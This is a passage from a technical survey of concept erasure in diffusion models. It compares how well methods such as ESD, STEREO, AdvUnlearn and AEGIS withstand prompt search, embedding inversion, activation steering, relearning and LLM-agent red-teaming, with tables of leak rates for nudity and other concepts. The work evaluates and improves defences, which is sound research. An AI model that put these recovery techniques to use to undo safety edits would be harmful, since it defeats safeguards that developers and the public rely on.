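*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compared erasures of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on plain prompts, Ring-A-Bell, prompt search with UnlearnDiffAtk, and embedding search with Concept Inversion. The paper's own method, also called BARRIER, limits how far a layer's output may move outside the region of activations that the target occupies. The table gives FID on ordinary captions and ASR on each test.

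| Method | FID | Plain prompts (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) | Prompt search (%) | Embedding search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.13 | 74.73 | 90.52 | 90.27 | 94.73 |
| MACE | 13.42 | 6.31 | 5.26 | 41.93 | 66.31 |
| ESD | 14.49 | 3.15 | 35.79 | 43.15 | 86.31 |
| UCE | 14.49 | 20.00 | 35.78 | 70.52 | 70.52 |
| RECE | 14.90 | 4.21 | 9.47 | 53.08 | 46.31 |
| STEREO | 15.70 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
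| AdvUnlearn | 15.84 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 3.40 | 66.31 |
| BARRIER | 16.61 | 3.15 | 16.84 | 37.89 | 13.68 |

ESD seems to erase the concept on plain prompts, but under embedding search it leaks almost as often as the unedited model. STEREO's leak rate is 4.21% under both searches. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, has no leaks on Ring-A-Bell but a 66.31% leak rate under embedding search, so this protection can be narrow.

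Most of the rates in the table are multiples of 1/95, so the test probably used 95 images. On plain prompts, ESD would then have produced the erased concept in three images and STEREO in one, which is too small a difference to rank them. Under embedding search, the counts would be 82 for ESD and 4 for STEREO. Four of the rates under prompt search (for the unedited model, MACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn) aren't multiples of 1/95, so they may come from tests of a different size.

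The FID column probably contains an error. ESD and UCE have the same FID and CLIP score, but another table in the paper gives FIDs of 14.07 for UCE and 14.41 and 15.10 for the two versions of ESD.

### The preferred method changes

BEUS combines ASR and FID to rank the entries in each column. Computing it separately for each test, again with natural logarithms, shows how much the ranking depends on the attacker.

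| Method | Plain prompts | Prompt search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.422 | 0.371 | 0.301 |
| ESD | 0.419 | 0.364 | 0.181 |
| RECE | 0.416 | 0.339 | 0.355 |
| STEREO | 0.414 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.414 | 0.412 | 0.294 |
| BARRIER | 0.408 | 0.365 | 0.398 |
| UCE | 0.401 | 0.280 | 0.280 |

ESD ranks second on plain prompts, ahead of STEREO, but under embedding search it ranks last and STEREO ranks first. The reversal would hold even if the doubtful FID were 15.10, since ESD would still narrowly beat STEREO on plain prompts (0.416 against 0.414). It also holds with base-10 logarithms.

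Moving from ESD to STEREO adds 1.21 points of FID and removes 2.1 percentage points of leakage on plain prompts, 38.9 under prompt search and 82.1 under embedding search. At ESD's plain-prompt scores, BEUS requires about 6 points of erasure for each added point of FID, so a reduction of 2.1 points is far too small to justify the move, while 82.1 is far more than enough.

Adaptive attacks also reverse the choice made under a leakage budget. A developer who allows at most 5% leakage and picks the method with the lowest FID within that limit would choose ESD when testing on plain prompts, but STEREO when testing with either search. Under embedding search, only STEREO meets the limit.

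Averaging over tests, as Saha and colleagues do, helps but can hide where a method is weak. Over all four tests, AdvUnlearn's average ASR is 17.7% and BARRIER's is 17.9%, which gives them BEUS scores of 0.397 and 0.393. But AdvUnlearn resists prompt search almost completely and is highly vulnerable to embedding search, while BARRIER is more vulnerable to prompt search.

An embedding learned through search also works across many prompts, so one attacker can do the search once and share the result with others. Even if the leakage rate on plain prompts is only 3%, the effort needed to find the first working embedding matters more than the share of attempts that succeed.

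### Learned embeddings and inverted images

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested how much attackers gain from seeing the edited model in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplane and cat, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. They then used an object detector to measure the share of generated images in which the erased class appeared, which they call the concept reproduction rate.

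In one attack, the attacker fits a text embedding to pictures of the target. In another, the attacker works back from a picture of the target to the starting noise that would reproduce it. This technique, called inversion, is routine in image editing. Weng and colleagues ran each attack once with access to the edited model during the search and once with access only to the original model. The inversion results below are for an empty prompt.

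| Test | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts naming the target | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, original model only | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted image, original model only | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted image, edited model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

The unedited model generated the target in 96.1% of images from prompts that named it, so a white-box attack undoes almost all of the erasure by ESD and UCE. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, does better against learned embeddings but still fails more than half the time. It does no better than ESD and UCE against inverted images.

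The embedding attack is roughly twice as effective against ESD when the attacker has the edited model's files. This is the clearest measure here of how much publishing weights helps an attacker. Weng and colleagues consider such white-box access rarely realistic, but it is the normal case for an open model. Even without the files, adding slight noise to the reference pictures raised the attack's success rate from 41.2% to 74.0% against ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% against UCE.

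Inversion against UCE needs no access to the edited model. UCE changes only how the network processes text, and an empty prompt has almost no text for that change to affect, so the edited model probably behaves much like the original. Naming the target in the prompt lowered reproduction for all three methods because the edits still respond to the name, although reproduction stayed above 50% in the white-box test. An attacker can avoid this reduction by leaving the name out.

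High scores for inverted images are weaker evidence than they appear that a model retains the concept, because the attacker starts with a picture of the target and the recovered noise carries much of that picture. A good enough generator might rebuild an image of something it had never learned to draw. A rate of 94% therefore mixes what the model retains with what the attacker supplied. The test is still informative because a model can fail to rebuild the picture, though most edited models do rebuild it. *VisualErase* reports a text-free inversion attack on Van Gogh's style that succeeded on 76% of attempts with the unedited model, 60% with ESD, 46% with STEREO and none with the paper's own method.

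### Steered away, or made unlikely

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two mechanisms that may explain why some edits fail when the attacker stops using the target's name. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with classifier-free guidance, so the target's name produces something else but the model can still generate the target. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the unconditional likelihood of the target, making such images improbable under any prompt.

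Judging by its design, ESD looks like avoidance, because its training sets no goal for the empty-prompt prediction. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely, looks like removal. The task vector method may also be removal. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the direction opposite to the change from fine-tuning.

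To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested for the erased concepts in several ways. In one test, the edited model finished an image that the original model had begun, taking over after 10 of the 50 denoising steps. Another test added extra noise at every step and kept the best of several attempts. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept, and the last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

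| Method | Target named (%) | Prompt search (%) | Learned embedding (%) | Finishing an image (%) | Extra noise (%) | Unrelated concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
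| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

When the prompt names the target concept, leakage is below 5% for all seven methods, so a developer could hardly choose between them. When the attacker uses a learned embedding instead, leakage ranges from 0.6% to 71.2%. UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD behave as if they avoid the concept, while gradient ascent behaves as if it removes it.

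The three methods that withstand learned embeddings keep only 52% to 60% of unrelated concepts, against 70% to 75% for the other four. Across all seven, the rank correlation between leakage under a learned embedding and accuracy on unrelated concepts is 0.93. This fits the idea that removing a concept does more harm than hiding it. But the table includes only one setting per method, so the pattern could also arise because those three methods were run at harsher settings.

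The division into two kinds is not clean either. STEREO holds up against learned embeddings but drew the target in 21.2% of the images that the original model had begun. Some of that success belongs to the original model, which by step 10 has already settled much of the layout. When STEREO took over after five steps, the rate was 3.2%. Task vectors resisted learned embeddings too, yet the edited model could still fill in a masked part of *The Starry Night* recognisably. (Lu and colleagues' classifier scores for this masking test are less useful, since the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that nobody had masked. Every method scored between 62% and 69%.)

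The extra-noise test is the simplest, and in one way the most worrying, because an ordinary user could undo part of the erasure by accident by switching to another standard sampler. Lu and colleagues compared samplers on ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE. The erased concept appeared close to 0% of the time with the usual deterministic sampler, 13% to 20% of the time with a standard sampler that adds some randomness, and 22% to 31% of the time with their extra noise.

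No single attack found every surviving concept. In one example with "church", extra noise brought the target back in models where both prompt search and a learned embedding had failed. A failed attack doesn't prove that the concept is gone, so the rates in these tables are better read as lower limits, although false alarms by the detectors can inflate them.

### Signals from the original model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether erased concepts could be recovered by changing the edited model's activations, without changing the prompts or weights. They compared the activations of the original and edited models, using sparse autoencoders to find the features whose response to the target had weakened. During generation, they added those missing responses to the edited model's activations as a fixed signal. They counted the concept as recovered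 if the target reappeared far more often than with a random signal of the same size.

The audit, called SAE-Audit, covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even before the audit, the edited models still drew the target concept for about a fifth of the prompt and seed combinations, so these were excluded. Of the 78 pairs of method and concept, 67 had enough properly erased images left to test.

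The audits recovered the erased concept in 40 of the 67 cases. They succeeded in 26 of 28 cases involving objects or nudity, and in 14 of 39 involving styles and copyrighted characters or logos. For nudity, the signal restored the target in 48% of images after ESD-u, 59% after UCE and 77% after MACE.

The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues audited every pair twice, choosing the network layers by a different rule each time, and kept the better result on the same test images. With only one rule, the total would have been 22 or 37. They call the whole set exploratory, and they repeated one case, cats erased with UCE, on new scenes with every choice fixed beforehand. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for a random signal and only 21 for the original model. The same pair had scored 76% in the first round, but that round excluded prompts on which the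 original model failed.

The figures may also be too low. Shi and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 32 for the auditor's signal (not for the erasure) and kept the one that worked best on validation images. In an earlier set of 72 audits, 32 worked best in 31, so the best value for those may be above the range tried. Fifteen of those 31 already counted as recoveries, and a wider range might have added some of the other 16. But a stronger signal also does more damage to the images. At high strengths, the recovered bicycles were often a pattern of repeated frames that had displaced the person in the prompt, and the detector still counted them.

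It is also unclear what a recovery proves, because the signal comes from the original model and carries information about the target into the edited one. When the team applied the signal for cats to a model from which cats had been erased, but prompted it for dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, up from 2. The edited model can evidently still turn the signal into a cat, but Shi and colleagues leave open whether it kept any knowledge of its own about which signal to use.

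For comparison, they ran attacks with other kinds of access on the same edited models. For four of the pairs, the table gives the share of images in which the target returned. Each entry is based on 16 to 38 images, none of which showed the target before the attack.

| What the attacker changes | Cat, UCE (%) | Nudity, ESD-x (%) | Nudity, ESD-u (%) | Van Gogh, ESD-x (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, by search | 45 | 88 | 8 | 0 |
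| Sampler noise, best of 24 tries | 8 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
| Text embedding | 89 | 24 | 40 | 100 |
| Activations (the audit) | 76 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| Weights | 61 | 76 | 76 | 100 |

No attack is strongest for every concept. After erasure with ESD-x, prompt search restored nudity far more often than a learned embedding did, but it never restored Van Gogh's style, which the embedding restored every time. A developer who tested only with prompt search would wrongly conclude that ESD-x had removed the style. Over all 67 pairs, learned embeddings succeeded on 66% of images and prompt search on 42%.

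The quality of the attack matters as much as its type. In *VisualErase*, Concept Inversion recovered Van Gogh from ESD in only 8% of images, whereas Shi and colleagues report 100% for ESD-x. The classifiers differ, but the attack in *VisualErase* also seems to have been weak. Against the unedited model, it produced the style in 60% of images, compared with 76% for a plain prompt, so its low success rate against ESD is poor evidence of robustness.

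### Recovery by further training

An attacker who can change the weights can train the concept back in. *TEA* calls this a relearning attack, in which a small amount of data is enough to recover the target. Shi and colleagues trained the edited model with the original as a guide, and the target came back in 61% to 100% of images (bottom row of the table above), even for nudity after ESD-u, where searching for a prompt had achieved almost nothing.

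Erased concepts may be harder to restore by fine-tuning in newer models. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* notes that earlier studies, mostly on models like Stable Diffusion, brought erased concepts back even with small or seemingly unrelated datasets. On FLUX, erased concepts did not reliably return after fine-tuning on different data.

That test is milder than an attack. The paper's method adds a trained token to the attention layers, and the experiment moved this token, unchanged, to copies of FLUX that had already been fine-tuned on other data, such as pictures of Pokémon. This shows that the token still works on a modified model, but the experiment did not train the erased model on pictures of the target. Anyone with the files could also delete the token.

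### Why the knee falls too early

A strength sweep on plain prompts measures whether the target's name still produces the concept. Lu and colleagues edited models at increasing strengths, generated 25 images per concept from the name, and used CLIP to measure how far those images had moved from the original model's. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength. With ESD, it grew quickly and then flattened. They interpret the flat part as the point where the name has the same effect as an empty prompt, so a stronger edit changes little.

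The knee rule picks the erasure strength at the bend in the curve, where erasure stops improving. On plain prompts, this happens once the concept's name no longer produces the concept. An attacker who uses a learned embedding or a chosen starting noise does not rely on the name. The flat part of the curve therefore does not measure how much of the concept that attacker can still recover, and leakage may still be high at the bend.

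The results from *BARRIER* give a rough answer if we treat its seven methods as seven strengths. On plain prompts, only MACE, ESD and STEREO are on the Pareto front of leakage and FID. When both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ESD scores 0.47 for damage and 0.60 for erasure. This puts it above the line that joins the other two, so ESD is the knee. Under either search, ESD is not on the front, because MACE leaks less and has a lower FID. Under embedding search, the front consists of MACE, RECE and STEREO. RECE scores 0.65 for damage and 0.32 for erasure, well below the line that joins the other two, so the curve has no knee. Most of the gain in erasure comes at the high-damage end, which a developer who stopped at the plain-prompt knee would not have tested.

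The example is limited because different strengths of one real method would lie on a smoother curve, and because ESD is the knee only if its doubtful FID is about right. With an FID of 15.10, ESD would fall below the line, but its collapse under attack does not depend on FID.

A developer can avoid the problem by attacking every model in the sweep instead of only the chosen one. According to figures from Shi and colleagues, fitting an embedding takes about 1.1 hours per edited model and concept, and a round of prompt search takes about 1.2 hours on a data-centre GPU. Attacking the models at ten strengths would therefore take about 23 hours for one concept. For a fine-tuning method that needs an hour to train at each setting, this roughly triples the time the sweep takes. For a closed-form edit, the attacks would take up almost all of the time.

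## Does more strength or adversarial training make erasure hold?

If the chosen setting fails under attack, a developer can raise the strength of the same method or use adversarial training, which attacks the model during the edit and erases whatever the attack finds. More strength helps somewhat. Adversarial training helps a great deal against the kind of attack it uses, but often much less against other kinds.

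### Three strengths under an automated search

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of strength. Its system, STACE, uses language model agents to search for weaknesses over several rounds, ten in a full test. In each round, one agent draws on a library of summarised papers to propose a strategy for bringing the erased concept back. A second agent criticises the proposal, and a third writes code that runs it on the edited model and generates ten images. A recognition model checks the images for the concept, and a summary of the result feeds into the next round.

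Xue and colleagues erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, training for 100, 200 or 500 epochs, so strength here means training length, not $\eta$. The table gives the share of the ten strategies that produced the target in at least one of ten images.

| Concept | 100 epochs (%) | 200 epochs (%) | 500 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Bird | 90 | 90 | 50 |
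| Dog | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Andy Warhol | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Pablo Picasso | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Van Gogh | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Mickey Mouse | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Superman | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Nudity | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Violence | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Average | 69 | 68 | 39 |

Going from 100 to 200 epochs made no difference. At 500 epochs the average fell by 29 points, about four standard errors if the strategies are independent, so the improvement is real. But every concept still came back at least once, and eight of the ten came back in the first round.

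Some of the drop may come from code failures rather than erasure. The agents' code ran for 92% of strategies at 200 epochs but only 71% at 500, and a strategy that never runs counts as a failed attack. Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, so they can't be used to correct for this. For dogs at 500 epochs, for example, 30% of strategies reportedly ran and 50% succeeded.

The measure also favours the attacker, since a strategy needs only one hit in ten images to pass. If the recognition model raised a false alarm on 5% of images, a strategy that never worked would still pass 40% of the time. But false alarms can't explain most of the successes at 200 epochs, because 51.1% of individual images showed the target.

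Xue and colleagues put the language-model fees at about 8 cents per round. If that holds at every strength, finding a working strategy costs about 12 cents against the 200-epoch models and 21 cents against the stronger 500-epoch ones, not counting the computing power to generate the images.

Retention wasn't measured for the 500-epoch models, so some of their resistance may come from general damage. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) ruined two models by switching off parts of their own method. No attack succeeded on either, but the models could no longer draw coherent images, so FID rose from 15 to 91 in one and 87 in the other.

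### Erasing what the attack finds

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $c$ for a text embedding, Yin and colleagues write them as

$$c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_c\; L_{\text{adv}}(c;\, \theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{era}}(\theta;\, c_{\text{adv}})$$

The search loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the embedding makes the edited model draw the target, and the erasure loss $L_{\text{era}}$ is low when that embedding no longer does so. Each pass through the loop blocks one embedding, and the next search looks for another that still works. RECE, described earlier, is a fast version of the same idea that alternates between a closed-form edit and a search.

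AdvUnlearn runs the adversarial search during ESD's training and replaces the target's name in the loss with the embedding the search has just found. It trains the text encoder instead of the noise predictor and adds a loss term to protect ordinary outputs. STEREO first collects strong adversarial embeddings, then removes them in one round of fine-tuning.

The search takes most of the time. In Yin and colleagues' timings, AdvUnlearn took 1,170 minutes per concept, 950 of them on searching. STEREO took 40 minutes, 33 of them on searching, and plain ESD also took 40. The search is slow because $L_{\text{adv}}$ is an average over many random combinations of noise and denoising step, and the search has to estimate it again after every adjustment. AdvUnlearn uses one new random sample per adjustment, while RACE, another adversarial method, draws a single sample and reuses it throughout.

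Yin and colleagues tested how these shortcuts affect the search by running it on half-erased ESD models and using CLIP to score how well the resulting images matched the target. The average score was 26.22 with 100 samples per search, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one. A weaker search finds embeddings that only partly represent the target, so the loop erases the wrong thing.

Their method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, when the embedding's encoded meaning drifts from the target's name. Erasing a concept takes four minutes. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompt search succeeded on 73.94% of 142 nudity prompts at $\lambda = 0$, 12.68% at 0.1 and 37.32% at 0.5. It succeeded on 80% against ESD, which has no adversarial training loop, so the loop helped little without the penalty. At 0.5, the search during training probably stays so close to the name that it misses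 parts of the concept the name doesn't cover.

Searching for more adversarial embeddings per round also soon brings little further benefit. Doubling the number from eight to 16 lowered the attack success rate from 12.68% to 11.97%, a difference of one prompt out of 142, and raised FID by about a point.

Broad concepts remain hard to erase. Prompt search still succeeded on 37.62% of prompts after S-GRACE erased violence, and on 73.47% after it erased illegal activity. Yin and colleagues found that the embeddings for these concepts drifted from the target in every round. Adversarial training can erase only what its search can represent, and no single embedding represents "illegal activity" well.

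### Robust against which attack?

S-GRACE searches for embeddings near the target's name, and it does best against attacks that start from a prompt. P4D, like UnlearnDiffAtk, is a prompt search. Yin and colleagues also ran Concept Inversion, an embedding search. The table gives the success rates after nudity erasure and the FID on ordinary captions.

| Method | Plain prompts (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) | P4D (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Concept Inversion (%) | FID |
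|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 5.00 | 19.72 | 49.00 | 47.00 | 71.13 | 16.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75 | 16.90 | 19.72 | 21.13 | 57.75 | 15.04 |
| STEREO | 3.52 | 7.75 | 29.58 | 30.99 | 5.63 | 15.70 |
| S-GRACE | 2.11 | 5.63 | 14.79 | 12.68 | 59.86 | 15.01 |

STEREO is the only one of the four methods that uses Concept Inversion in its own loop, and the only one that withstands it. S-GRACE has the lowest FID and the best results of the four on every other test, but it fails against Concept Inversion more than half the time.

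STEREO's 5.63% shows only that Concept Inversion, the attack STEREO trained against, rarely succeeded. UnlearnDiffAtk made 31% of prompts produce nudity. Because a prompt is itself a sequence of embeddings, those successful prompts are working embedding sequences that Concept Inversion didn't find.

Robustness also carries over only partly to related models. Yin and colleagues moved S-GRACE's edited text encoder into other generators that use the same encoder. Prompt search succeeded on 12.68% of prompts for the model they had edited, but on 22.70% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 43.97% for DreamShaper, a community model.

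Comparisons between papers are harder still. These are the reported rates for the same attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, on the same base model after nudity erasure.

| Reported by | STEREO (%) | AdvUnlearn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Miksa and colleagues | 4.21 | 3.40 |
| Saha and colleagues | 5.41 | 5.42 |
| Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS* | 14.08 | 64.79 |
| Yin and colleagues | 30.99 | 21.13 |

Li and colleagues applied every method to the noise predictor, while AdvUnlearn normally edits the text encoder. This difference may explain AdvUnlearn's 64.79%. The spread for STEREO has no such obvious cause. A developer can't compare a robust setting's score in one paper with a rival's score in another, and needs to run both attacks on both models.

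### Projecting the gradient

Stronger erasure moves the weights further from the original model, which raises the question of whether the loop can limit that drift without weakening the erasure. Li and colleagues start by observing that a single name describes a concept poorly. When they erased "nudity" with ESD, the model's response to "naked" changed a lot, but its responses to "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less.

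AEGIS therefore searches for two embeddings at each step. One brings back the erased concept, as in AdvUnlearn. The other is meant to lie near the centre of the whole concept, and it replaces the concept's name in ESD's negative-guidance target.

To limit the drift, AEGIS adds a penalty of half the squared distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. The gradient of that penalty is $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss. The two conflict when $g_e \cdot g_r < 0$, because a step that improves erasure then also takes the weights further from the original. In that case the update uses

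$$\hat g = g_e + \lambda\, g_r, \qquad \lambda = -\,\omega\,\frac{g_e \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}$$

and otherwise it uses $g_e$ alone. With $\omega = 1$ this is the rule from *Z-Erase* with a tolerance of zero.

If $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_e = (-2, 1)$, an ordinary step moves along $-g_e = (2, -1)$, and its first coordinate carries the weights away from the original. At $\omega = 0.5$ the gradient becomes $(-1, 1)$, which halves that movement. At $\omega = 1$ it becomes $(0, 1)$, and the distance from the original weights doesn't grow to first order. So $\omega$ works as a retention setting between 0 and 1.

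Li and colleagues say that $\omega$ starts at 0, to give erasure priority, and increases during training. But their printed update rule lowers $\omega$ for as long as the conflict lasts, so it is unclear which schedule produced the results.

They removed the parts of AEGIS one at a time and measured nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk. The unedited model has an FID of 16.70.

| Version | Attack success (%) | FID |
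|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn on the noise predictor | 64.79 | 19.34 |
| AEGIS without the central embedding | 52.11 | 17.54 |
| AEGIS without the projection | 26.24 | 19.84 |
| AEGIS with $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08 | 17.31 |
| AEGIS | 8.45 | 17.43 |

Choosing a better embedding to erase against accounted for most of the improvement. The projection improved both erasure and image preservation, which changing the strength along a single trade-off curve could not do. Without the projection, the penalty seems to interfere with erasure and still fail to protect the images. The results for a fixed and a moving $\omega$ differ by eight prompts out of 142.

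The main experiments used only prompt attacks, so they don't show whether AEGIS shares S-GRACE's weakness to Concept Inversion. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS 26.76% of the time, three times as often as on version 1.4.

### Widening the erased subspace

PARSE is the name of Saha and colleagues' projection method, described earlier. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of directions it erases and $\mathcal{R}$ for the set it retains. After each edit it searches for an embedding, called a trigger, that still produces the target. It maps the trigger to a value vector $v$ and removes the parts that the two sets already cover:

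$$\tilde r = (I - \mathcal{R}\mathcal{R}^\top)(I - \mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $\lVert\tilde r\rVert$ exceeds 0.6, PARSE adds the direction of $\tilde r$ to the erased set and searches again, for at most five rounds. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose the first coordinate is a retained direction, the second is already erased and the third is neither. A trigger at $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ leaves a remainder of length 0.8, so PARSE erases the third coordinate and the trigger shrinks to $(0.6, 0, 0)$. A trigger at $(0.8, 0.36, 0.48)$ leaves a remainder of only 0.48, so PARSE does not erase the third coordinate.

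In both cases the component along the retained direction, 0.6 or 0.8, remains however many rounds the loop runs. It is an example of the overlap that Wang and colleagues measure with $\kappa$. If that component is enough to draw the target, the target still leaks, because the method keeps the component to protect the neighbour.

Adding the expansion step to the rest of PARSE cut the success rate of Concept Inversion on nudity from 24% to 3.41%, and that of UnlearnDiffAtk from 27% to 5.41%. The rate on plain prompts was 2.09% with or without the step, so a developer tuning only on plain prompts would have had no reason to add it.

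FID also improved, from 14.70 to 14.24, which is strange for an edit that removes more of the model's values. The unedited model scores 14.23, so robust erasure barely changed FID.

The threshold made little difference in the range that Saha and colleagues tried. At thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the success rate of Concept Inversion was 3.52%, 3.41% and 3.44%. Most triggers were probably well above 0.8 in the early rounds and well below 0.4 afterwards. If so, the threshold mainly determines when the loop stops.

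The size of the retained set may matter more. It averages about 40,000 vocabulary items per target, but a value vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has at most 1,280 coordinates. Directions from that many varied words would fill the whole space and leave no direction to erase. A working version can therefore protect only some of them, and the number it protects is another strength setting.

PARSE's trigger search fits an embedding to pictures of the target, as Concept Inversion does, so its 3.41% has the same limitation as STEREO's 5.63%. PARSE's good results on prompt attacks are better evidence of broader protection.

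### What robustness costs

Adversarial training appears to do little harm to retention, as measured by FID. In Saha and colleagues' nudity tests, FID was 14.95 for ESD, 15.82 for AdvUnlearn and 16.71 for STEREO. Tests on individual concepts show greater harm from STEREO, which preserved 18% of neighbouring concepts in Wang and colleagues' study and 52.8% of unrelated concepts in Lu and colleagues'.

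A method can also gain robustness by editing a different part of the model, without a search loop. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) train only the first block of the text encoder but compute the loss at its last block, where the full meaning of a prompt forms. Their method, HiRM, pulls the output for target prompts toward random vectors (HiRM-R) or, in HiRM-S, toward a related safe meaning, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

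These are some of their nudity results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Ring-A-Bell column gives the highest rate across three lists. FID here appears to measure distance from the unedited model's images.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 78.95 | 74.65 | 3.91 |
| HiRM-S | 1.05 | 19.01 | 6.75 |
| HiRM-R | 2.11 | 22.54 | 8.05 |
| SalUn | 2.11 | 9.80 | 11.33 |
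| RECE | 1.05 | 21.83 | 29.65 |

HiRM-S resists attacks about as well as RECE and does far less damage to ordinary images. It still produces the erased concept on one prompt in five when the attacker can search against the model.

Because HiRM changes only the text encoder, a developer can combine it with an edit to the image generator. On FLUX, ESD alone left nudity on 41.05% of prompts in one Ring-A-Bell list, and adding HiRM-R lowered this to 12.63%. Adding it to EraseAnything, a method built for FLUX, lowered the rate from 29.47% to 3.16%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions changed by at most 0.001. Two moderate edits in different places may work better than one strong edit, although the FLUX tests used only fixed prompt lists.

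In a harder retention test, Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-S, trained to remove nudity, with an image generator from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities. Recognition of the celebrities who were not meant to be erased fell from 88.48% to 79.30%, but the CLIP score on captions barely reflected the drop.

### Selecting a strength under attack

A selection rule has to take account of attacks directly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* writes the problem as

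$$\max_{\theta}\; E(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta) \le \varepsilon_{\text{keep}} \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}_\pi(\theta) \le \varepsilon_{\text{atk}}$$

where $E$ is erasure without an attack, $D$ is the change in concepts that should survive, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of attacks. The attack limit applies to the worst attack in the set.

In practice $E$ is often close to its ceiling at every strength worth considering, so maximising it does little to narrow the choice. It is more useful to keep the limit on the worst attack and pick the strength that does the least damage within that limit, which turns the rule into a leakage budget. If the target overlaps heavily with neighbouring concepts, there may be no strength that satisfies both limits, and the developer then has to relax one of them or change the method.

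The paper's own method, CeFlune, compares how each linear module in the network responds to a prompt for the target and to an empty prompt. It then fine-tunes the modules that respond most strongly to the target, so that their response to the target's name resembles the original model's response to an empty prompt. CeFlune has the lowest average success rate over five attacks among the methods compared, but the formula doesn't limit an average. In Yin and colleagues' results, S-GRACE averages 8.8% over plain prompts and three attacks, but Concept Inversion, which isn't in that average, succeeds against it 59.86% of the time.

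A sweep should therefore plot damage against the highest attack success rate at each strength. The attacks should come from different families, with at least one fixed prompt list, one prompt search, one embedding search and one attack on the starting noise. A second prompt search adds little, because prompt searches tend to give similar results. In Yin and colleagues' table, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk differ by at most about two points for each of the four methods, while Concept Inversion differs from both by more than 20 points for every method.

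Taking the worst of several noisy measurements overstates the leak a little. If five attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and the developer tests each on 142 prompts, the highest measured rate will average about 13%. Picking the best strength from a long sweep understates the leak, because the chosen setting scored best partly by chance, so the developer should measure it again on new prompts.

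Some attacks should stay out of the sweep. An attack that the method trains against can't be the main evidence that it is robust, as STEREO's scores show. An attack used to pick the strength has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the developer kept the setting that happened to do well against it. The final check needs a different family of attack, not just new prompts for an old one. If the model fails that check and the developer changes the strength in response, the next check needs a different attack, because this one has become part of the selection.

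A success rate also means little without the attacker's budget, which includes access, computing power, pictures of the target and number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

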